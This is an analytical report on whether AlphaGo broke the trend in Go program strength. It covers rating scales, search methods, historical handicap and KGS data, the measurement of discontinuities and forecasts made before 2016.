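# Was AlphaGo a discontinuity in the trend of Go program strength?

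## Go ranks, Go programs and what counts as a discontinuity

AlphaGo is a computer program that plays the board game Go, built by DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014. In October 2015 it beat the European champion Fan Hui by five games to none, the first win by a program over a professional on the full-size board without a handicap. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, described this as a feat that people had believed to be at least a decade away. By late 2017 newer versions had beaten the best human players and then one another. Go programs had been improving for decades before AlphaGo, so the win over Fan Hui could have continued the existing trend or been far above it. To tell which, we need a scale of playing strength and a rule for measuring how much earlier a result came than the trend predicted.

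### Grades, stones and Elo ratings

Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A stone stays where it is unless the opponent surrounds and captures it, and the player who encloses more territory wins. Black moves first, which is an advantage, so White receives extra points, called komi (7.5 in the games between AlphaGo and Fan Hui).

Amateur Go grades rise from about 30 kyu for a beginner to 1 kyu, and then from 1 dan to 7 dan. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 dan to 9 dan. One amateur grade corresponds to roughly one handicap stone, which the weaker player places on the board before White's first move. A 3-dan amateur who gives a 1-dan amateur two stones should therefore win about half the games. Professional grades are much closer together, at perhaps a quarter to a third of a stone each. No authority calibrates the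 grades worldwide, so a 2-kyu player in one country may be a 5-kyu player in another. Ranks on KGS, the online server where humans and programs both play, also differ from national ones.

Elo ratings start from game results instead. Each player has a number, and the difference between two numbers predicts how often the stronger player wins:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Suppose A has a rating of 2,230 and B one of 2,000. The exponent is −230/400, or −0.575, and 10 to that power is 0.266, so A should win 1/1.266 of the games, which is 79%. A gap twice as large, 460 points, gives 93%. Silver and colleagues state the same 79% for 230 points and equate that gap with about one amateur dan grade on KGS. (They print the formula with a natural exponential, which would give only 64%. Their 79% follows from the usual base of 10.)

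Only differences between ratings are meaningful, so a rating scale has to be anchored at one point. Silver and colleagues anchored theirs to Fan Hui's professional rating of 2,908. A list with a different anchor will give different numbers for the same programs, and the spacing between grades also varies between systems. The European Go Federation puts amateur grades 100 points apart and expects a 1-kyu player to beat a 2-kyu player 71% of the time, while the expected figure is 83% in the American Go Association's system. A gap of 1,000 points is a little over four grades on DeepMind's scale and ten on the European one.

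Most of the older evidence about Go programs comes from games against humans, often with large handicaps, and somebody has to bring all these games onto one scale. Nick Wedd did so for the graphs in computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*. He assumes that:

- one amateur grade equals one handicap stone, and a stone means the same at every level of play;
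- one professional grade equals a third of a stone;
- professional 1 dan equals amateur 6⅓ dan, which puts professional 9 dan at amateur 9 dan;
- a handicap of n stones is worth n − ½ stones.

The half stone in the last assumption comes from the first handicap stone. Black would have moved first anyway, so Black gains only the komi that White normally gives up in a handicap game, which is worth about half a move.

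One of Wedd's cases shows how the conversion works. At the end of 1997 three Taiwanese trainee professionals, whom he counts as amateur 6 dan, each gave Handtalk, then the leading program, an 11-stone handicap. A 6-dan player giving 11 stones plays at an effective strength of about 6 kyu (10½ grades below 6 dan falls between 5 and 6 kyu, and Wedd takes the lower). Two of the humans lost, so Handtalk was probably no weaker than 7 kyu. The third won, so it was probably no stronger than 5 kyu. A single game gives only a loose, one-sided bound, but the estimate tightens as games with different handicaps accumulate.

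The same rules put Fan Hui, a professional 2 dan, at amateur 6⅔ dan and Lee Sedol, the 9-dan professional whom AlphaGo played next, at amateur 9 dan, a difference of 2⅓ stones. No human holds a grade above 9 dan, so once a program beats 9-dan players without a handicap, human grades can't measure how much stronger it is.

Wedd lists several weaknesses in his data. He treats national and server grades as equal, although they are not. The "leading programs" in his list may have been a grade or so weaker than the strongest program of the day. The hardware ranges from two-core laptops to the more than a thousand processors AlphaGo used in 2015.

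The assumption that a stone means the same at every level also causes trouble when converting stones to Elo. Silver and colleagues ran a tournament in which three existing programs played both with and without a four-stone handicap. With the stones, Pachi's rating rose by 458 points, Zen's by 525 and Crazy Stone's by 597. Under the tournament's rules, which kept the komi, four stones amounted to three free moves, so one free move was worth about 153 points to Pachi, 175 to Zen and 199 to Crazy Stone. Pachi was the weakest of the three, and all three values are below the paper's figure of 230 points per dan grade. The sample is small, but it suggests that a stone is worth more Elo points as play gets stronger. A trend that is straight in stones may then curve upward in Elo, and the choice of scale can by itself make a jump look larger or smaller.

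### How Go programs choose a move

Early Go programs combined hand-written knowledge with the kind of search that worked in chess. A chess program of this type looks ahead through the possible moves and replies, scores the resulting positions with an evaluation function, and picks the move that leaves it best off against the opponent's best play. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, traces this design to the 1950s and names Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as its best-known product. The design worked poorly in Go for two reasons. A Go position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, against 35 and 80 in chess, so Go has on the order of 10^360 possible sequences of moves and chess has about 10^123. Also, nobody managed to write a good evaluation function for Go, because the value of a group of stones may depend on fighting that is still dozens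 of moves away. GnuGo, an open-source program of this generation, reached 5 kyu on KGS. According to Wedd, extra processor power did almost nothing for Go programs between about 2000 and 2006.

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which arrived in 2006, did away with the hand-written evaluation. To judge a position, the program plays the game to the end with quick, partly random moves and records who won. One playout is weak evidence, but the average over thousands is informative. The program also keeps a tree of the positions it has visited. In each simulation it walks down the tree, preferring moves with a good average but adding a bonus for moves it has seldom tried. At the edge of the tree it adds a new position, runs a playout from it and records the result for every position on the path. A move that has won 60 of 100 simulations will get most of the later ones, but a move that has won 2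 of 4 will still be tried again, because four trials are too few to judge it by. When time runs out, the program plays the move it has visited most often. More simulations give better averages and a deeper tree, and many processors can run them in parallel, so hardware began to matter again. Programmers then added statistical models of expert play, based on simple board patterns, to steer the search toward sensible moves. By 2015 the strongest commercial programs, Crazy Stone and Zen, both held 6 dan on KGS, and the open-source program Pachi held 2 dan.

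AlphaGo kept the tree search and added deep neural networks to it. The policy network gives each legal move in a position a probability. Silver and colleagues trained it on 28.4 million positions from games between strong KGS players (6 to 9 dan) until it predicted the human's move in 57% of a million held-out positions. They then had a copy of it play against earlier copies of itself and adjusted it toward moves that won. The value network estimates who will win from a given position. When they trained it on complete human games, it memorised the results, with an error of 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. They avoided this by training it on some 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game, which made the two errors nearly equal (0.226 and 0.234).

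During the search, the policy network's probabilities set the size of the bonus for untried moves, so the program concentrates its simulations on a few plausible moves out of the 250. The value network shortens the look-ahead by evaluating a position without playing the game out. In 2015 AlphaGo also ran a playout and gave the two evaluations equal weight. The 2017 version, AlphaGo Zero, used a single network to suggest moves and evaluate positions, dropped the playouts and learned only from games against itself.

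### The versions of AlphaGo

The names now in use come from *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, October 2017), DeepMind's second paper on AlphaGo.

| Version | Date | Opponent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 5–9 October 2015 | Fan Hui, professional 2 dan and European champion | 5–0 in formal games, 3–2 in informal games |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles | 4–1 |
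| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | Leading professionals, online | 60–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero (three days' training) | October 2017 (publication) | AlphaGo Lee | 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days' training) | October 2017 (publication) | AlphaGo Master | 89–11 |

Master also won a match in China in 2017 against Ke Jie, whom DeepMind (2017) describes as the world number one. Zero's listed opponents are all earlier versions of AlphaGo, so estimates of its strength relative to humans depend on estimates of theirs.

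Accounts of AlphaGo's match against Fan Hui usually leave out the informal games. Fan Hui had agreed beforehand that only the formal games, with an hour of thinking time for each player, would decide the match. He won two of the five informal games, which were faster. To rate AlphaGo Fan, though, Silver and colleagues counted all ten games and ignored the difference in time limits. By the formula above, eight wins in ten correspond to a lead of about 240 Elo points over Fan Hui. A score of 5–0 or 60–0 gives no finite estimate, since any sufficiently large gap would fit it. Ratings for players who never lose therefore depend on prior assumptions in the rating software and on chains of intermediate opponents, which makes the figures for the strongest versions of AlphaGo less certain.

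### Measuring a discontinuity

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of artificial intelligence, has worked out a way to put a size on such jumps. In AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* a discontinuity is an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above what one would expect from extrapolating the past, and its size is the number of years of earlier progress that would have produced the same gain. The arithmetic is in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*:

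size in years = (new level − last level) / earlier yearly rate − years since the last level

In an invented example, the best Go program is rated 1,000 in 2000, 1,300 in 2009 and 1,600 in 2012, and a new program reaches 2,250 in 2015. The record rose by 600 points in the 12 years to 2012, or 50 a year. At that rate, the new program's 650-point gain would have taken 13 years, until 2025. It took three, so the discontinuity is ten years.

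That answer depends heavily on the baseline. If the years since 2009 represent the true recent pace, the rate is 100 points a year and the same program is only three and a half years early. The fitting method matters too. AI Impacts uses the average rate between the first and last points of the chosen period. An ordinary least-squares line through the three invented points rises by only 46 points a year and does not reach 2,250 until the middle of 2027, which makes the program about twelve and a half years early.

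AI Impacts lets the researcher choose the period and whether to fit a straight line or an exponential. It reports only jumps of ten years or more, calls those of a hundred years or more large, and calls a jump "robust" only if the earlier data formed a clear trend, because a new point that misses the line is not very surprising when the data are sparse or noisy. The ten-year threshold is demanding, since no chess program between 1984 and 2018 meets it in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*.

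The formula subtracts the years that have passed, so a burst of progress after a standstill does not count as a discontinuity if it only catches up with the old trend line. Plaat writes that Go programs had been stagnant around strong amateur level for years before AlphaGo. If that is right, part of any jump is catching up. AI Impacts also excludes measures that start at zero, because the formula treats the first step up from zero as infinitely many years of progress. Whether a program has beaten a professional without a handicap is a measure of that kind. The answer changed from no to yes in October 2015, which was historic, but the size of that change can't be expressed in years without a graded measure such as stones or Elo.

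A jump in level is also different from a change in slope. If the successors of the invented 2015 program gain 50 points a year, as earlier programs did, the trend has jumped once and then continued at its old rate. If they gain 650 points every year, the field has entered a period of faster progress, and the 2015 program was the first sign of it. Nobody could have known in 2015 which of these would happen. The forum post *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* follows the AI researcher Paul Christiano in drawing the same distinction for the world economy, where a further increase in the rate of growth need not be a discontinuity. The post's example is the industrial revolution, which seems sudden on a scale of millennia but also fits a single curve that keeps getting steeper.

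AI Impacts keeps the old trend after one surprising point and generally starts a new one after two in a row. Even while the old trend is kept, the first jump changes its average rate. With the hypothetical 2015 program included, the average rate since 2000 is 83 points a year, so another gain of 650 points in 2016 counts as a discontinuity of less than seven years. How abrupt the 2016 and 2017 versions of AlphaGo look therefore depends on whether one measures them against the programs before AlphaGo or against a record that includes AlphaGo Fan.

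This evidence covers only what was public, and DeepMind's staff knew more. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui in early October 2015, but Silver and colleagues published the result only on 27 January 2016. For more than three months, the best publicly known Go program played at amateur level, while a program that could beat a professional already existed. DeepMind did not publish the details of AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master until October 2017. AI Impacts dates an advance to when it can be sure the advance had happened, so it records progress made at some unknown point between 2010 and 2015 under 2015. That convention is sensible for historical records, but it can make several years of private work look like a single advance.

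*AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, a wiki page about AlphaGo's place in the debate over how suddenly AI might advance, raises the question of whether DeepMind itself saw a discontinuity. The 2017 paper by Silver and colleagues partly answers this for AlphaGo Zero. It plots the program's rating over three days of training, and the curve climbs smoothly from random play and passes AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours. The climb was gradual over those hours, but it is a jump on a scale of years, which is how one measures the progress of a field. For the earlier versions, the useful evidence would be the monthly ratings of DeepMind's internal programs in the run-up to October 2015. If those ratings climbed steadily, the people building AlphaGo had some warning of what was coming. The jump in the public record would still be just as large, because outsiders could compare only the programs they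 knew about.

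## The measured strength of Go programs from the 1980s to 2015

The usual estimate is that Go programs improved by about one stone a year before AlphaGo. It comes from Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Grace collected handicap matches, ranks on KGS and estimates by people in the field, and concluded that programs had kept up this pace for three decades. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* repeats her figure and notes that it doesn't account for anything after 2013. Her data end about two years before AlphaGo beat Fan Hui in October 2015, and her series vary considerably in quality.

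### The Ing Challenge

The best early evidence comes from prize matches. Each year until 2000, the Ing Foundation of Taiwan held a tournament for Go programs, and the winner then played three young players, usually trainee professionals. A program that won two of the three games with 17 handicap stones earned 100,000 Taiwanese dollars. The prizes rose as the handicap shrank, up to 40 million for winning an even match, and the foundation paid each prize only once. Wedd lists the results on computer-go.info. The last column below shows the grade of a player who would have an even game with that handicap, according to his conversion rules.

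| Year | Program | Opponents | Handicap | Program's wins | Even game for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Goliath | three 5-dan players | 17 | 3 of 3 | 12–13 kyu |
| 1991 | Goliath | three 5-dan players | 15 | 0 of 3 | 10–11 kyu |
| 1993 | Handtalk | three 12-year-old 3-dan players | 15 | 1 of 3 | 12–13 kyu |
| 1994 | Go Intellect | three youth players | 15 | 0 of 3 | unknown |
| 1995 | Handtalk | three youth champions aged 9 and 10 | 15 and 13 | 2 of 3 at each | unknown |
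| 1996 | Handtalk | three young players | 11 | 0 of 3 | unknown |
| 1997 | Handtalk | three trainee professionals | 11 | 2 of 3 | 5–6 kyu |
| 1998–2000 | Many Faces of Go, Go4++, Wulu | trainee professionals | 9 | 0 of 9 | 3–4 kyu |

Grace estimates from the handicaps that programs improved by a bit under one stone a year, in jumps. The estimate depends on where the series ends. The handicap fell by six stones in the six years from the first prize in 1991 to the last in 1997, or one stone a year. If the three failures at nine stones count as years without progress, it fell by six stones in nine years, or two thirds of a stone a year.

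Some of the jumps in the record come from the prize rules. The prizes were two stones apart and programs had one chance a year, so an improvement of a single stone could not have shown up. Handtalk won the 15-stone and 13-stone prizes on the same day in 1995, so the record in Grace's chart drops by four stones at once. Some of that gain may have come gradually since 1991.

The opponents also changed. In 1991 Goliath beat 5-dan players with a handicap suited to a player of 12 to 13 kyu. Two years later Handtalk lost two games out of three to 3-dan children with a handicap suited to the same grade, so these results show no progress between 1991 and 1993. The estimate for 1995 is less certain because it depends on the grade of the youth champions Handtalk beat with 13 stones. If they were 6 dan, the grade Wedd generally assigns to the trainees, Handtalk was 7 to 8 kyu. If they were 3 dan, like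 the children of 1993, it was 10 to 11 kyu. Grace found no good data on the hardware or the time limits.

The Ing Foundation called 17 stones a "16-move" handicap, because Black places 16 stones before the players start to alternate. Confusing the two numbers gives an error of one stone, which is half the difference in handicap between successive prizes. Wedd suspects that this confusion explains why some published tables differ from his.

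### Wedd's graph and its blind spots

Wedd plots such games on one graph by drawing a ribbon for each result. When a program beats a human, a black ribbon covers the levels the program is unlikely to be at, from one stone below the human's handicap-adjusted strength to the bottom of the graph. When the human wins, a white ribbon runs from one stone above the adjusted strength to the top. The Handtalk match of 1997 appears as two black ribbons from 7 kyu downward and a white one from 5 kyu upward, so Handtalk's strength was probably between 7 and 5 kyu. The ribbons are partly transparent, so the two black ones look denser together.

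The one-stone margin is modest. DeepMind equates a gap of one dan grade with a 79% win rate for the stronger player, so the weaker player still wins about one game in five. Computer-go.info accordingly calls the levels under a ribbon only "slightly improbable".

A much bigger problem is that opponents could learn to beat a particular program. Four months before Handtalk won with 11 stones, the professional Janice Kim gave it 25 stones and won by only a few points, as Müller notes in *Computer Go Game Records*. By Wedd's rules, this game puts Handtalk no higher than about 19 kyu, 13 grades below the estimate from the Ing match. In July 1998 Jean-loup Gailly, a 5-kyu amateur who had studied Handtalk's weaknesses over many games, gave it 17 stones and won. The next month, at the US Go Congress, a 5-dan amateur gave Many Faces of Go 29 stones and won. *Two Representative Computer Go Games* uses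 this game as a severe test of a top program.

Wedd thinks that someone who keeps playing the same program can improve his results by nine stones or more. His graph includes only games with handicaps below 18 stones, which excludes those played with 25 and 29. He also believes that programs became harder to exploit from 2008, when all the leading ones used Monte Carlo methods, because their play has a random element and a human can't count on them to repeat a blunder.

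If he is right, his graph overstates the strength of 1990s programs and understates later progress. The best program reached 6 dan on KGS in March 2012. That is a gain of 11 grades, or 0.8 a year, if the starting point is 6 kyu in late 1997, and 24 grades, or 1.6 a year, if it is the 19 kyu of Kim's game. The first rate is the better guess for games between opponents new to each other, as AlphaGo and Fan Hui were, but the second is twice as high.

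The only evidence from before the Ing matches is scattered games and opinions. The British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* puts Jon Diamond's 1973 program at about 20 to 25 kyu. Interim.2, which Walter Reitman and Bruce Wilcox described in 1978, beat a 22-kyu player. Grace's longest series consists of estimates, which she labels "Educated Guesswork", by David Fotland, who wrote Many Faces of Go, and by Sensei's Library, a Go wiki. Fotland warned that the data from before programs played on KGS are poor, because programs seldom entered human tournaments and so had no ratings. Taken at face value, the rise from 22 kyu in 1978 to 6 dan in 2012 is 27 grades in 34 years, again about 0.8 a year.

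### The standstill before 2006 and the step after it

From the last Ing match in November 2000 until March 2008, computer-go.info lists only three full-board games between a human and a program. Programs won all three, but with 15 stones against players of about 6 dan in 2001 and 2005, and 9 stones against a player of about 5 kyu in 2003. By Wedd's rules, these wins show only that the 2001 and 2005 programs were at least about 10 kyu and the 2003 program at least about 14 kyu. Handtalk had already done better in 1997. GnuGo's 5 kyu rank on KGS is also close to Handtalk's level, so very little improvement is visible over these years. The British Go Association notes that the rate of advance had slowed by 2006.

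Processors kept doubling in power every two years, but Go programs gained little from it. Wedd explains that chess programs used the extra speed to read deeper, while Go programs had no effective use for it. Levy and Newborn, whom Grace cites, estimated that a chess program needs six times the speed to look one move further ahead. With alpha-beta search, the standard way of skipping lines that can't affect the result, the speedup needed for each extra move is at best about the square root of the number of legal moves. That is about six for the 35 moves in a typical chess position and about 16 for Go's 250. One extra move in Go would therefore take four doublings of speed, or eight years. Even then, the program would have had to judge the resulting position with an evaluation that often misjudged which groups would survive.

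Monte Carlo tree search removed both obstacles, because it judged positions by playouts and a faster computer could run more of them. In September 2006, Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published UCT, the rule for choosing which moves to simulate, while a French team was working on a closely related method.

David Doshay, who worked on the conventional program SlugGo, dated the changeover to Monte Carlo programs in a mailing-list thread started by Drake (2014). SlugGo ran on 72 processor cores and won every KGS computer tournament it entered on the full-size board from June 2005 to May 2006. In December 2006 it came third, behind Monte Carlo programs, in an event with long time limits. By March 2007 it was eighth even with a shorter limit of 18 minutes a game.

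Games against humans let us estimate the size of the step. In March 2008 the program MoGo lost to a 5-dan professional who gave it nine stones, which puts it at about 2 kyu or below. In August, running on a supercomputer with 3,200 cores, it beat the 8-dan professional Myungwan Kim with a nine-stone handicap. By Wedd's rules, that is a performance of at least 1 kyu, while Kim judged MoGo to be 2 or 3 dan. In September Kim won twice giving seven stones, which suggests MoGo, now on 800 cores, was no stronger than about 2 dan. Crazy Stone reached roughly the same level on eight cores, beating a 4-dan professional with eight stones in September and with seven in December.

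If these programs were around amateur 1 dan and the programs of 2006 around 5 or 6 kyu, the new method brought five or six grades in two years. Whether this was a discontinuity depends on the baseline. At the Ing pace of one grade a year, Handtalk's successors would have reached 6 dan by 2008, so even after this gain programs were about five years behind the trend. Against the flat years before 2006, the same gain is an enormous jump, because at a rate near zero it would have taken an arbitrarily long time. The data are too sparse to choose between these readings with confidence, since the list includes no full-size-board games between humans and computers from between October 2005 and March 2008.

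### Ranks on KGS

From 2007 there is a better source. Programs played many rated games against humans on KGS, and Fotland's complaint about missing ratings no longer applied. Grace draws on the server in three ways:

- For Zen19, an account of the commercial program Zen, she averaged the rating at the times it played tournament games in each month and checked the result against archived rating data. Progress from 2009 to 2013 was close to one dan a year.
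- For the KGS computer tournaments of 2005 to 2013 she plotted the rank of every rated entrant. She gives no separate slope for these.
- Sensei's Library lists the date at which various programs first held a rank for at least 20 rated games in a row. Here progress was around one stone a year.

All three use ratings from one server, so their agreement is mainly a check on Grace's arithmetic. She describes the Sensei's Library list as a sanity check on her method. The tournament series has the most gaps. On one list of entrants at KGS, seven of the 14 programs have no rank, including the winner. Grace's chart for 2009 to 2013 also includes only programs that reached a dan rank at some point.

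The hardware also varied. The entrants in the *Hundred and thirteenth KGS Computer Go Tournament* (2015) ran on anywhere from six to 80 cores. These differences may well add noise to a chart of many programs. If the strongest program's hardware keeps growing, the programs themselves will also seem to improve faster than they did.

The difference between KGS ranks and national ones matters less for measuring a rate of improvement. The British Go Association describes the KGS scale as slightly weaker than the European one, close to the American one and rather stronger than the Japanese one. A constant offset shifts the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. The difference does affect the slope when a series begins with handicap games in Taiwan and ends with KGS ranks, as every long series here does.

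Time limits also affect the ranks. In June 2011, Go forum member yoyoma pointed out in *Computers reach 5d on KGS* that the best programs were playing at 15 seconds a move and typically ranked about one stone lower at slower settings. The slow version of Zen reached 5 dan in January 2012, some months after the fast one.

A match with slow time limits and a motivated opponent supports the general picture. John Tromp, a 1 or 2 dan amateur, had bet $1,000 that no program would beat him in a match before 2011, and he defeated Many Faces of Go 4–0 in December 2010. In the rematch of January 2012, with 90 minutes each, he lost to Zen 3–1. The blog post *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012), by a player of similar strength, describes the result as a shock.

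### The slowdown after March 2012

The dates when Zen's accounts first reached each new rank are the clearest measure of the pace of improvement just before AlphaGo. The first date comes from the report on the *Forty-sixth KGS Computer Go Tournament*, and the others from yoyoma's two forum threads.

| Date | KGS rank | Account and hardware |
|---|---|---|
| March 2009 | 1 dan | Zen19, four cores |
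| August 2010 | 3 dan | Zen |
| June 2011 | 5 dan | Zen19D, six linked computers with 26 cores |
| March 2012 | 6 dan | Zen19D |
| January 2016 | 7 dan | Zen19X, one server with 20 cores |

Zen gained five ranks in the first three years, or 1.7 a year. The next rank took three years and ten months, a rate of 0.26 a year. Each date is when Zen first reached a rank, so the coarseness of the ranks doesn't distort the intervals much.

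The delay surprised the people who followed these programs. In a poll in *Computers reach 6d on KGS* (yoyoma, 2012), 22 of 27 voters predicted that 7 dan would take two years or less. Zen reached that rank on 28 January 2016, one day after DeepMind announced AlphaGo's win. Another forum member objected that Zen had played only one even game against a 7-dan player. Within three days it had beaten several players of 7 and 8 dan, but in at least one of those games Zen had the advantage of playing without the usual komi.

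Hardware explains part of the contrast. Zen went from four cores in 2009 to 26 in 2011, or about 2.7 doublings, during the fast years. Grace puts a doubling of computation at around 100 Elo points, with diminishing returns, so the extra cores would be worth some 270 points, a little more than one of DeepMind's dan grades. That leaves about three of the four grades Zen gained between March 2009 and June 2011 to be explained by something else. The core count hardly changed after that, so progress in the slow years more closely reflects software alone, although newer cores were faster and one server uses its cores more efficiently than several linked computers.

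Handicap games against professionals are a second measure of program strength over the same period. Programs needed nine stones to beat an 8-dan professional in 2008. In March 2012 Zen beat Takemiya Masaki, a 9-dan professional, with five stones and then with four. On Wedd's list, programs won three of their six four-stone games against 9-dan professionals from 2013 to 2015. The only three-stone game in those years was in March 2015, when Crazy Stone lost to Cho Chikun. The first three-stone win over a 9-dan came in March 2016, when Zen beat Kobayashi Koichi.

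Two matches without handicaps against the German champion Franz-Josef Dickhut, an amateur 6 dan, come closer to a controlled comparison. He played Crazy Stone in 2014 and Zen in 2015, under similar time limits. His European rating was 2,537 at the first match and 2,547 at the second, a difference of a tenth of a grade. Each program won the first game by a point and a half and lost the match by three games to one. These results show no sign of a gain in program strength between the matches, but four games per match are too few to rule out a gain of one grade.

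Single games are a noisy measure of strength. The program DolBaram beat Cho Chikun with four stones in March 2015, a performance between 5 and 6 dan by Wedd's rules. That November it lost to Lian Xiao, a 7-dan professional, with four stones and with five, and won only with six, which fits a strength of about 3 dan. The British Go Association also notes that it isn't clear how seriously professionals took these exhibition matches. If they were careless in 2012 and more careful by 2015, the handicaps would understate the programs' progress.

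The KGS dates can lag behind a program's actual strength, because a program can earn a rank only while its operators keep it online. Zen19D went offline within two days of reaching 6 dan, and a strong version that nobody connected to the server would not appear in the KGS record. So Zen might have reached 7 dan somewhat before January 2016 if its programmers had tried.

Measuring strength in Elo instead of stones doesn't remove the slowdown. The handicap experiment by Silver and colleagues suggested that a stone is worth more Elo points at higher levels, so equal gains in Elo would look smaller in stones as programs improved. In that experiment, however, the value of a free move varied by only 30% between the weakest program and the strongest, while Zen's rate of improvement on KGS fell to less than a sixth of what it had been. Elo ratings from programs playing each other could check this,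 but CGOS, the server that keeps such ratings, had stopped between 2012 and 2015, according to Yamashita's *CGOS max rating graph* (2020).

The slowdown therefore looks real, though its exact rate is based on one program gaining one grade. Wedd adds that programmers began to consider deep neural networks late in 2014, so the method AlphaGo used may have contributed to even this slow progress.

### Which rate to use as the baseline

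| Period | Change in the best public programs | Grades a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–1997 | 17 to 11 handicap stones in the Ing Challenge | 1.0 |
| 1997–2008 | about 6 kyu to about 1 dan | 0.6 |
| 2009–2012 | 1 dan to 6 dan on KGS | 1.7 |
| 2012–2016 | 6 dan to 7 dan on KGS | 0.26 |
| 1991–2015 | 11–12 kyu to 6 dan on KGS | 0.7 |

Grace's figure of one stone a year fairly describes the KGS years she covered but is somewhat too high for the longer record. At that pace, a program starting from Handtalk's 6 kyu in 1997 would have been far beyond 9 dan by 2015, when the best public programs held 6 dan. The average of 0.7 stones a year for 1991 to 2015 is better supported than any of the shorter rates, because the errors in its two endpoints are spread over 24 years. It also includes at least one earlier standstill, which ended when a new method arrived. The rate since 2012 is closer to what someone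 watching KGS in the autumn of 2015 would have expected for the following year.

A one-stone lead is about a year and a half of progress at 0.7 grades a year, or almost four years at 0.26.

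## Extrapolations of the trend made before 2016

Google's *AlphaGo* (2016), a blog post about the win over Fan Hui, stated that experts had expected it to take at least another ten years for a program to beat the best humans without a handicap. Those experts were giving opinions, and few people had worked out a date from data. In 2007, Feng-hsiung Hsu predicted 2017 from the growth of hardware. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita predicted 2015 from the progress of Go programs. In 2014, Nick Bostrom predicted about 2024 from a rate of one dan a year.

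### Hsu's forecast from hardware

Hsu, one of the designers of the chess machine Deep Blue, wrote in *Cracking Go* (IEEE Spectrum, 2007) that "a world-champion-level Go machine can be built within 10 years", using the same deep search that had worked in chess. He based this forecast on chess rather than on the past progress of Go programs. In chess, each additional ply (one move by one player) of look-ahead had added 200 to 300 rating points, and he expected Go to behave the same way once a machine could search deeply enough and evaluate the positions it reached.

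The number of moves was one obstacle. Hsu counted at least 200 choices per turn in Go. Alpha-beta search cuts the effective number of choices to about its square root. Null-move pruning also abandons a line if the player would still be well off after passing, and Hsu thought that using it throughout the search would bring the number down to about the fourth root. The fourth root of 200 is 3.8, while the square root of chess's 38 choices is 6.2. On these assumptions, looking 12 plies ahead in Go, as Deep Blue typically did in chess, would require searching no more positions than Deep Blue had to.

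Judging the positions at the end of each line was harder, because the program has to search further to see which stones will survive. Hsu estimated that each judgment would require searching between 1,000 and 1,000,000 extra positions, provided the program could reuse results from one part of the tree in another. At the upper end, a Go machine would need a million times Deep Blue's speed of 200 million positions a second.

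He reached the million by multiplying three factors of a hundred:

- a single chip made with the newest process of 2007 could be more than 100 times as fast as the whole of Deep Blue;
- 480 such chips working together would give at least another factor of 100;
- ten more years of Moore's law would supply the rest.

Only the last factor is an extrapolation. It assumes that processing power doubles every 18 months. If it doubles every two years, the factor is 32 and the machine still searches about 64 trillion positions a second. Hsu's "gut feeling" was that one trillion would be enough. His date therefore depended much less on Moore's law than on the two assumptions about search and on someone paying for the chips.

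Numenware's *Can the Game of Go Be Cracked by Brute Force?*, a blog post written in reply, objected that Hsu's plan was the old Deep Blue model with a few adjustments, and that Monte Carlo methods were the most promising direction. The blogger was right about the method, since AlphaGo used a Monte Carlo search guided by neural networks. It beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, about a year and a half before Hsu's ten years ran out. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue had against Kasparov, whereas Hsu had planned for up to a million times more than Deep Blue. Hsu was right about the date but expected a different method to succeed, so his forecast is weak evidence that progress in Go was predictable.

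### Forecasts from the progress of Go programs

According to *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016), Yamashita, who wrote the Go program Aya, extrapolated the trend in Go programs' strength as of 2011 and predicted that they would reach superhuman play four years later. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage published the essay just before the match against Lee Sedol.

Brundage doesn't give Yamashita's slope or his estimate of the champion's strength, but a gain of one stone a year reproduces the date. In June 2011 the best program held 5 dan on KGS, and Wedd's scale puts a 9-dan professional at amateur 9 dan, which leaves four grades to gain in four years. Grace reported the same rate two years later. Zen had been gaining about 1.7 grades a year since 2009, and at that rate it would have closed the gap by the end of 2013. If Yamashita measured strength in stones, he must have used a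 slower, longer-run rate or placed the champion higher than Wedd does.

Grace's 2013 report studied past progress and supplies only a rate of improvement, one stone a year, not a forecast of when a program would beat a professional. To get a date from that rate, a reader had to add a starting point and the distance to professional strength, and assume that the rate would hold.

Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, remarked briefly in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) that programs had been improving by about one dan a year, and that if this continued they might beat the world champion in about a decade. The best programs of 2014 held 6 dan, and ten more years at that rate would bring them to 16 dan. The champion would therefore have to be at 16 dan on an amateur scale, seven grades above Wedd's figure. Perhaps Bostrom thought that top professionals were that much stronger. He may also have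 rounded up generously to allow for slower progress near the top.

The second possibility would have been reasonable, because progress had already slowed. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), who developed the Go program Fuego, wrote that same summer that programs had improved rapidly after Monte Carlo methods arrived but more slowly over the past few years. They still expected programs to reach the level of human grandmasters eventually, but gave no date. Bostrom's rate of one dan a year described 2009 to 2012 fairly well but no longer held when his book came out.

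Less formal forecasts also made unstated assumptions about how much programs still had to improve. In the 2011 forum thread where yoyoma announced that Zen had reached 5 dan, one member noted that it had reached 1 dan only about two years earlier, called the progress stunning, and estimated that better-than-human play was "maybe 10 years" away. At that rate of about two grades a year, 10 years would allow for about 20 grades of improvement.

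### One slope, several dates

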